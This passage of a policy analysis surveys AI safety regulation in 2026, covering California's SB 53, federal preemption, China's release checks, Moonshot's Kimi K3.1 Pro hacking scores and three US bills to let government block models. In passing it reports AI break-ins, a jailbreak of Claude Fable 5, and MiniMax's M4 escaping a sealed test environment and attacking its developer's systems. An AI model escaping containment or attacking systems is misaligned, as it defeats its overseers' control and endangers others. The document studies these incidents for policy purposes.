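Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI break-in. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have moved state policy forward by about two years. The two-year estimate is plausible for audits, which could have begun before the break-ins, but an auditor might still have missed the problem. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to change as threats evolved.

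Other critics object to the law's basic approach. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI, such as safety and accountability, and finds that it matches them only partly or vaguely. This result depends on the choice of principles, since a disclosure law will do badly on any test that requires more than disclosure. But it is consistent with what happened in 2026, when SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk, did not cover the most serious incidents of the year.

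Arnold and Llerena would keep the approach but change the reporting rules. They want companies to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even when nobody is hurt, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or poor security. Under their proposal, a company could send a short notice first and the details after it has dealt with the emergency. The authorities would have the power to investigate and could share what they learn with people able to use it. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with the federal government but does not mention sharing the quarterly summaries. The RAISE Act lets New York share both.

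Defenders of the narrow definition worry that a broader one would overwhelm officials with reports. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The concern is fair for minor incidents, but break-ins by models seem rare enough for companies to report each one. If the law had required a report on every harmful run in Anthropic's first search, California would have received six.

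Others object that even light rules are premature. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, calling the risks behind it "hypothetical". The break-ins have weakened that argument about cyberattacks, but not yet about disasters on the scale that SB 53 describes. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret their opposition. Khanna added that the federal government was the better regulator.

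### Whether Washington can override the states

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. The Trump administration wants federal preemption of state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on such laws but dropped it. Trump then tried to discourage them by executive order.

The December 2025 order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026), Trump's reason was that American dominance in AI strengthens the country's security and economy, while excessive state rules stifle innovation. The order also threatened to restrict federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard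 that would replace conflicting state rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state AI laws, including future ones.

An executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. Zhang and colleagues conclude that state laws of this kind generally stay in force unless Congress acts. The task force can still sue, but it must persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

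One possible legal argument against SB 53 is that it regulates business far outside California, because a company will not write a separate safety framework for each state. The Supreme Court made this argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farms elsewhere. A free-speech argument may be more promising, because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. A safety framework looks more like product information than those reports do, but it also contains a company's opinions about future dangers, and a court might decide that the state cannot force a company to publish those opinions.

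The practical case for a single national rule is reasonable, since fifty different laws would cost more to follow than one and cyberattacks can cross state borders. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on national security, where states often lack the expertise. So far, though, the differences between states are small. One framework can satisfy both California and New York, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will also meet California's 15-day one. But the differences are growing. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, that also requires outside evaluation, and California may add the powers proposed in November.

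If the federal government adopts an incident-reporting rule at least as strict as the two states' own, state officials may let companies follow it instead, although New York would still want copies of the reports. SB 53 also overrides newer rules on the same subject from California's cities and counties, so the state accepts the case for uniform rules inside its borders. Several bills in Congress would settle the dispute in different ways. Much depends on whether a federal law would let states keep stricter rules. If it did not, and its own requirements were weak, it would cancel California's stricter rules and leave companies with fewer duties than they have today.

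## China's checks before release

Since August 2023, companies in China have needed government clearance before they can offer a new chatbot to the public. This requirement began almost three years before the US government blocked Anthropic's Fable. But the compulsory check mostly concerns what a model writes. The Chinese government has dealt with weapons and loss of control mainly in non-binding guidance.

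### How a model reaches the Chinese public

The duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). As Zhang and colleagues explain, providers must register a model and pass a security assessment if the model can shape public opinion or mobilize people, as almost any popular chatbot can. They must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), such services must also file a description of their algorithms with the CAC. Officials can warn a company that breaks the rules, order it to fix the problem or suspend the service.

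A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out a procedure for meeting these aims. The company first assembles records showing that its training data complied with the rules and that it has a plan for monitoring the model in use. It then tests the model for 31 risks in five areas: forbidden content, discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of individual rights, and unreliable service. A tester might ask the chatbot to insult an ethnic minority or reveal somebody's address. The standard does not require the company to test whether the model can break into a computer network, such as a hospital's.

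The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, which is not binding by itself. However, this one contains the concrete criteria for a compulsory assessment, so a company that used different criteria would presumably have to convince the regulator that they were as good.

Officials have considered a broader test. A February 2024 draft told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. The 31 risks in the final standard do not include these. Adding them would also require testers to score models differently. Under the 2024 text, a model passed if 90% of a sample of its answers were acceptable, which may be adequate for tactless remarks but not for instructions for making nerve gas.

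### Guidance on disasters

The clearest official language on catastrophic risk is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and China's computer emergency response team first published in 2024. It covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. The September 2025 update made preventing loss of control one of its principles and warned that models absorb knowledge about weapons during training.

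*China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2026, extends it to AI agents and open-source models. Mills says it mandates controls on content and data, but the earlier versions were not binding, and officials normally need a law or regulation behind such a framework before they can punish anyone.

Separate emergency-response guidelines, also from September 2025, sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten types, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model. They advise providers to prepare for emergencies, watch for early signs, contain the damage and then review their response. They also recommend automatic monitoring of what users ask and what the model answers. This approach works well for a chatbot on the provider's own servers, where staff can see an attack and cut off the user.

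| Instrument | Legal force | Coverage of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding on public services | Nothing specific |
| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but sets criteria for the binding assessment | No tests for weapons or loss of control |
| Emergency-response guidelines, 2025 | Guidance | Cyberattacks generated by AI |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Guidance in its first two versions | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
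| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, 2026 | Binding, but addressed to the state | Risk monitoring and assessment in general |

Guidance can still show where binding rules are heading. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that the country needed early warning and emergency response for AI. Zhang and colleagues write that the standards committee's non-binding documents may eventually become mandatory.

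### New rules and enforcement in 2026

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes it as requiring ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments for AI. But Article 20, as quoted in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment". Developers' duties under the article therefore depend on rules that officials have yet to write. *Boiling the Frog* also describes a separate requirement that organizations working on AI set up internal ethics committees.

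Enforcement during the year focused on the labeling of AI-generated content. Mills reports that the CAC penalized several apps, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, for breaking the labeling rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) likewise attributes the increase in enforcement to labeling rules and new rules for particular sectors. These cases show that the regulator will act against well-known products, but not how it would handle a model that helped someone make a weapon.

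In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) links the benchmark to concerns such as data leaks and invented facts. By November officials were preparing new legislation, as well as safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) connects the plan to fears that AI could escape human control, but gives no timetable.

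An opinion from the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). Under the official commentary, developers owe more care when their systems act more independently.

Draft export rules from October 16 come closest to addressing the dangers that worry Western governments. They would add 40 technologies to China's control list, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The rules would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict the export of AI tools that find software flaws. They would also ban the export of models trained on sensitive national data.

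EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft distinguishes between transferring a technology and providing access to it. This is almost the opposite of the US government's letter to Anthropic, which treated a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export. The Chinese approach makes more sense for open-weight models, because a company can cut off a foreign customer's access to its service but cannot take back weights that the customer has downloaded. The draft's scope depends largely on whether officials treat publishing weights online as an export, and whether they count a general coding model that can also write malware as malware technology.

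### What Chinese companies have promised

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model safety framework that other developers could adopt. It sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. One that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release. In biology, for example, a model crosses a red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread, and the framework recommends particular tests of biological knowledge to detect this.

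Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed China's AI safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 update put more emphasis on misuse in high-risk fields, and five more companies signed it.

The companies have published little to show that they keep these promises. Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published results of their risk evaluations. None of the three Chinese companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul had published one by December 2025, although five of the other 17 signatories had not done so either. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but did not release the results.

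DeepSeek went further around the start of December 2026, when it published a policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. These four categories are nearly the same as those in the European Union's Code of Practice. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax also withheld some abilities from the public version of its new M4 model. In tests, M4 had broken published encryption schemes, escaped from a sealed environment and attacked the company's own systems. MiniMax will offer the withheld abilities only to a few Chinese research institutions.

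Zhang and colleagues want to make such precautions compulsory. Under their proposal, the government would register a model only if its developer had a safety framework and the model had passed tests for dangerous capabilities. The framework would have to set several thresholds above the model's current abilities and name the safeguards for each. Regulators could require the Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing tests. They could set the thresholds themselves or, as California does, leave them to developers.

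This would change the procedure fairly little, since companies already submit documents and test results before release, and it would close the largest gap in the rules. Zhang and colleagues concede that frameworks are less useful against dangers nobody foresees, and that a company may report too little when it tests its own models. If developers chose their own thresholds, China would also have California's problem that a vague promise is safer for the company than a strict one.

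### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's recent releases show the benefits and limits of voluntary precautions. The company launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, CAISI (2026) released the results of a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

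K3.1 Pro followed on October 23. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. This time the company removed hacking material from the training data and the reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping the model's general programming skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

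*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test, in which models must exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the 57 points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3. They probably removed so little because hacking consists largely of reading and writing code, which is also what customers pay for.

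Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on November 4. Five weeks later, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on the institute's simulated networks. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on one small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful attack cost about $42, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. Neither model got through the hardest network. None of the networks had people defending them, so a well-guarded bank would be harder to attack.

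In June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Mythos 5. Less than five months later, anyone in the world could download a model with similar hacking capabilities.

### When nobody can recall the model

If testers miss a dangerous ability in a hosted model, the company can stop the harm by switching the model off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ability causes $1 million of damage a day. The damage would total $10 million if the company withdrew the model after ten days, but $730 million if criminals used downloaded copies for two years. A $50 million test that found the problem would be worth its cost only in the second case.

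China's present rules apply when a company offers a service to the Chinese public, so they are poorly suited to controlling the publication of a model's weights. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro in its apps 12 days before it published the weights, which it could not undo. A law could require separate approval for publishing weights. The period between the two dates would then be useful for testing, as it was for K3 in July, but only if someone could postpone publication when the results were bad. Neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute had that power. The British institute tested K3.1 Pro without CAISI and published its results only after the weights were out.

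A tester also has to examine the model as criminals could modify it, rather than as the company offers it. People who download a model can strip out its refusals, retrain it on hacking material and connect it to better tools, some of which may not exist when the test is done. Removing dangerous material from training should last longer than teaching a model to refuse, because it leaves less hidden knowledge to recover. It offers limited protection here, since K3's weights were already public and a group with enough computing power could train the model further on any material Moonshot left out.

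Developers and regulators will also disagree about what to compare a model with. Moonshot aimed to stay behind the best models of any kind, and it did, since OpenAI's newest models have beaten the network that defeated Kimi. But most criminals cannot freely use those models for attacks, so the more relevant comparison is with models they can already download. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open model was slightly better at hacking than K3.1 Pro, which suggests that the release added little to what criminals could already do. The British tests suggest that it added a good deal, perhaps because they require a model to carry out a long attack rather than exploit single flaws. A company that chooses its own test can pick one that supports releasing its model, so the law or the regulator should name the tests in advance.

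The AI Security Institute lists private hosting, adaptation to special tasks and safety research among the benefits of open weights, and Moonshot points out that organizations can use open models to find flaws in old software that nobody else checks. Delaying publication by a month or two would postpone these benefits without removing them, and the company could sell the hosted version in the meantime. Hospitals and power companies could use the time to search their own systems for flaws with the model before attackers had it. Anthropic gave selected organizations a similar head start with Mythos in April.

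After a model is published, a government can mostly act only on its users. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators restricted it at state-owned firms and government agencies. China's computer emergency team had warned that it might delete emails and important data after misunderstanding an instruction. Such restrictions can protect an office from careless use by its own staff, but they will not stop a criminal abroad who has a copy of Kimi.

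## Three US bills that would let government block a model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department shut down two Anthropic models under a law meant for exports. Three proposals in Congress would give the government explicit power to block a dangerous model. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she helped introduce in July. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of their SAFE AI Act for comment on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

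All three bills would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and subject advanced models to evaluation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider SAFE the strongest of the three (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). MONITOR comes closest to ordinary licensing, and FRONTIER leaves developers the most freedom.

### How Congress got here

The idea of requiring approval before release predates the break-ins. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) proposed keeping advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing program, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The program was also meant to collect test results that Congress could use to write later rules.

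The FRONTIER Act's direct predecessor took a lighter approach. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and LawAI notes that Trahan said she joined him because of Claude Mythos's hacking skills.

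The draft's preemption depended on the distinction between developing AI and deploying it, and American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questioned where the line would fall. A state rule on how a company tests a model during training is clearly about development, and one on how a hospital uses the model is about deployment. A rule that chatbots must refuse questions about nerve gas could be either, since companies teach models to refuse during training.

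On July 23 the sponsors introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the preemption now had no end date and that developers would decide whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweighed the dangers, although the government could halt the model afterwards. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is still talking to her but has not signed on to her version.

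A narrower, bipartisan bill by Representative Ted Lieu would require developers to build a way to shut their models down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use it in certain emergencies.

Senators also began to negotiate after a summer of break-ins. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have let the government block models and imposed a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. In return, the draft would have overridden state AI laws. On September 29, the day the companies signed the White House Accord, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to models. A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee Cruz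 chairs, published her own principles, which look to a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Over these six months, the power to block a model went from a minority idea to part of every serious proposal. In June, the bargain was that a federal safety law would replace stricter state laws, but none of the three bills would do so.

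### Who tests, and who can say no

| Question | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| At what stage? | The developer can release a model unless the government blocks it | Before release, which needs approval | Before any use, including use inside the company |
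| Against what standard? | No binding federal safety standard | The conditions for approval | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who can stop a release? | The government | The government, by withholding approval | The commerce secretary |
| Do stricter state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An independent verification organization is an outside body that checks developers' work, much like the auditors in the White House Accord but with a legal role. It lets the government use expertise it lacks, but again raises the problem of who chooses and pays the checker.

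The July version of FRONTIER used a threshold of 10^26 operations to define which models it covered, the same threshold as California's. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the count included later substantial changes to a model as well as its original training. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then substantially changed using another 2 × 10^25 would therefore be covered, because the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. Like every threshold on training compute, this one would miss a small model that is powerful because of better methods.

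Companies also update their models constantly, so an approval law must say when an update becomes a new model. In aviation, Boeing got the 737 MAX approved as an amendment to a 1967 certificate, which spared it some of the scrutiny a new type of aircraft would have received. An AI developer would have the same reason to describe a much more capable model as a minor update.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would fill most gaps in the bills' provisions on appeals. It normally allows a company to ask a federal court to overturn a final agency decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. A developer could therefore challenge an order to block its model under any of the three bills unless Congress ruled this out. SAFE's sponsors also promise due process, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety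 Legislation* (2026).

An appeal of this kind would help less under MONITOR, because an agency can keep a model off the market just by not deciding. Courts can order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, but rarely do so within the few months when a frontier model is worth the most. A licensing law therefore needs a deadline for the regulator as well as a right to sue.

### Eighteen months

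SAFE would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other duties would begin only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, those duties would start on January 1, 2029. At one model a quarter, roughly Anthropic's pace in 2026, each leading company would release six models before government evaluators had to see any of them. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem.

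The delay would give the regulator time to write standards, ask for comments on them and hire people who could apply them, since a company cannot meet a standard that does not exist yet. Some of this delay would also apply to FRONTIER and MONITOR, because someone has to set up the regulator and find competent verification organizations.

But some duties don't depend on new standards. Within a few months of the law passing, a company could admit government evaluators, report break-ins and keep its test environments sealed. Congress could start those duties early and delay only the pass mark.

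In the meantime the government would have to rely mainly on the emergency power. Jacobs describes it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Such a power is better suited to a model that is already attacking hospitals than to one that merely could, which is the kind of danger that testing before release is supposed to find.

### One model under each bill

Suppose one of the bills has passed and its duties are in force when a company finishes training a model on March 1, 2029. The company plans to give the model to its own engineers on March 15 and start selling it on June 1. Unlike its predecessors, the model can take over a hospital's computer network without help, but the company's tests have underestimated this ability.

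Under FRONTIER, a verification organization would examine the model and might discover the problem. There is no federal standard for the model to fail, so the company would decide how to respond. A careful company would add safeguards or wait, but one in a hurry could argue that the benefits outweighed the risk and release the model on June 1. To prevent that, officials would have to read the findings in time, block the release, and persuade a court if the company sued.

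Under MONITOR, the same kind of organization would do the testing, but the company could not sell the model on June 1 without approval. If an understaffed regulator had not finished by then, even a safe model would have to wait. But the license covers only release, so the company's engineers could probably have been using the model since March 15. A model that escaped from a research computer in April would cause damage before anyone had to decide on the license.

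Of the three bills, SAFE would stop a model earliest. Government evaluators already working in the company would test the model before the engineers got it. If the model failed the government's standard, the commerce secretary could block its release. This fits the evidence of 2026 best, since the break-ins happened before release. Some danger would remain, because an evaluator inside the company can also leave an internet connection open by mistake.

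None of the bills would have much effect on a company in Beijing, such as Moonshot AI, that published its model's weights. The US government could punish American firms that hosted the model, but it could not make the company wait for approval.

### A limit on how fast models improve

The SAFE draft would also let the government control how quickly a company's models improve, which neither of the other bills attempts. CAISI could require developers to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". It could also require specific levels of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this would let it forbid fully automated AI research.

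The reason for letting government block a model is that testing takes time. If AI systems designed their own successors, a company might develop several generations of models while an evaluator was still testing the first. The evaluators would fall further behind even if every model passed its test.

Inputs are the easier of the two to limit, because a regulator can count chips and measure electricity. But the same chips produce better models every year as methods improve. Progress depends roughly on the growth in computing power multiplied by the growth in how efficiently it is used. If CAISI wanted to hold the combined growth to four times a year, and better methods made training three times as efficient, a company's computing power could grow by a third each year. If automated research raised the efficiency gain to ten times, the company would have to cut its computing power by 60% to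 stay within the limit. A cap on chips alone would therefore fail when it was most needed, so the rule on human oversight belongs beside it.

A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, but it is harder to write. CAISI would have to choose a test, and tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On Moonshot's own hacking test, its models went from 33.3% to 90.5% between July and October 2026, before the company made its cuts. A limit of 20 percentage points per release would have caught that jump but could not catch the next model, which would have fewer than ten points left to gain however dangerous it was. Developers also learn what a model can do only as they train it, so they would have to stop and test it at intervals and be willing to leave it unfinished.

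In the clause as Hashim and colleagues quote it, developers specify the bounds, so much would depend on whether CAISI could reject a bound as too loose. The clause also allows CAISI to act but doesn't require it to, so an administration that wanted faster progress could leave the power unused. But the explicit wording would help in court. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic importance, so a regulator that tried to limit the pace of AI under a general duty to promote safety would probably lose.

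Many people in the industry want something like this, but pursued internationally. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. SAFE would bind companies under American law whether or not other countries did the same, so a strict limit could let other countries catch up with the US.

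A more cautious bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds to the same statement by having CAISI track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. Tracking alone wouldn't slow any developer down, but it would be a sensible first step because any numerical limit CAISI set now would be close to a guess.

### What OpenAI proposed, and a lesson from thalidomide

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license powerful models and be able to revoke those licenses. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, by contrast, would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release but would not let it block the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could go ahead with the release.

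The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a close reading of the blueprint, points out that this gate works only to the extent that CAISI's staff can keep up with every release. It also questions whether officials could enforce duties that depend on the phrase "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

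A deadline protects a company from an agency that never answers. American drug law once had a similar one. Under a 1938 act, a new drug could go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor. She kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. There were fewer than 20 known cases in the United States, where the company had only given out samples.

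The drug had nearly gone on sale under the rule, but Kelsey, a stubborn official, said no within the deadline. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a drug could not go on sale until the FDA approved it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could not say no within the deadline, as Kelsey did.

The stricter drug law also made patients wait longer for useful medicines. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since 1962, and he blamed the law for most of the decline. His critics replied that the number had already been falling and that many of the missing drugs would not have worked, which was probably true of some of them.

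Whether an unfinished test should hold a model back depends on the cost of delaying a safe model and the cost of releasing a dangerous one. If two more months of testing would cost the company and its customers $200 million, and a dangerous model would do $50 billion of damage, waiting is worthwhile when more than one in 250 such models is dangerous, assuming the extra tests would certainly find the danger. If they would find it only half the time, the threshold is one in 125. The risk may well be below the threshold for a model that is only slightly better than the last one, so a deadline after which the company can release it would be reasonable. For a model with a large jump in hacking or biology ability, the burden of proof should be on the company.

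### Anthropic's draft and the safety groups

Anthropic has written its own bill and circulated it on Capitol Hill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test companies and their models, and would have 72 hours to report such a risk. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. A judge in Washington, D.C., would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington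 block?* (2026).

Requiring a judge's decision would protect against arbitrary orders, but the threshold is very high. None of the break-ins of 2026 came near $1 billion in damage. The order against Claude Fable 5 would probably have failed too, since by Anthropic's account weaker models could do what the jailbreak made Fable do. The word "imminent" is a further obstacle, because criminals could take six months to turn biological information from a model into a weapon. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The government's present freedom to act has hurt Anthropic more than any other company, so it naturally wants strict limits, but these would make officials wait until a disaster was almost certain.

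Groups that campaign for AI safety want the opposite emphasis. On September 16, ARI and other organizations, including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). SAFE comes closest to meeting all three demands. FRONTIER falls short on binding government standards, and all three bills leave states free to go further.

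Supporters of independent evaluation disagree, though, about whether government or private organizations should do it. Government employees don't depend on the company for their income, but they answer to politicians. Private evaluators are less exposed to politics, but the companies they evaluate are their customers. A law could use both, with private organizations doing most of the testing and CAISI repeating a random sample of it, much as the researchers in Gujarat had some pollution readings rechecked.

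Schiff's bill relies on outside organizations, and in September he had already argued for independent monitors inside the companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compared AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. He wanted a law because a voluntary arrangement would cover only the companies that chose to join.

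### Large firms, politics and expertise

Critics of licensing often suspect that the largest companies want it because it would keep out competitors. They have a point, because testing could take up a larger share of a smaller developer's budget. If testing a model costs $25 million, the figure Scott Alexander used, that is 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion model and 5% of the cost of a $500 million one. Large firms can also lend their experts to the committees that write the standards.

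The objection is weaker for frontier models than for most products, because few start-ups can train one. As training gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold, so the regulator should raise it to exclude models that have become ordinary. Fees can also depend on a company's size. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a major drug application, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. A similar waiver for AI developers would cost little and remove most of the disadvantage.

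Political abuse is the more serious worry, as the officials who would receive these powers include the ones who sent the letter to Anthropic. Drug approval offers an example. In 2003 a company asked the FDA to let pharmacies sell the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription. The agency's scientific staff supported the request, but its leaders delayed. In 2009 a federal judge found that political pressure had influenced them. In 2011, with the other party now in the White House, the FDA was ready to allow sales to people of any age, but the health secretary overruled it. The FDA removed the age limit in 2013, after another court order.

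So the courts corrected the abuse, but the company waited ten years. By then an AI model would be worthless. A statute needs to work much faster. It could, for example, require the secretary to give written reasons within days and let the order lapse after 30 days unless a court extends it. Under any of the three bills, Congress would at least define the power. Without such a law, officials in 2026 blocked two models by letter and delayed others by request, and they did not publish their reasons.

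The third objection is that regulators don't understand the technology well enough to judge it. This applies most strongly to SAFE, which depends on the government's own evaluators. Placing 12 of them in each of five companies, at $400,000 each including equipment and security clearances, would cost $24 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget of about $15 million. AI companies can also offer the same people far higher salaries. An understaffed regulator would either approve models it had not examined properly or delay safe ones. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees illustrates the risk of inadequate examination.

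The FDA had a milder form of this problem in the 1980s, when new drugs often waited more than two years for a decision. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for reviewers, in exchange for meeting deadlines. Review times roughly halved within a decade. But in 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, which suggests that reviewers had rushed. FDA officials disputed the analysis.

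AI developers could easily pay such fees. A 0.1% charge on $25 billion of training costs would raise $25 million from a single model, enough for all 60 evaluators. The regulator would still have to persuade good researchers to work for a government that removed one CAISI director after four days.

### What the November elections change

The Democrats won the November 2026 elections and will take control of Congress in January. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. The reintroduced bills should have better prospects, because Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

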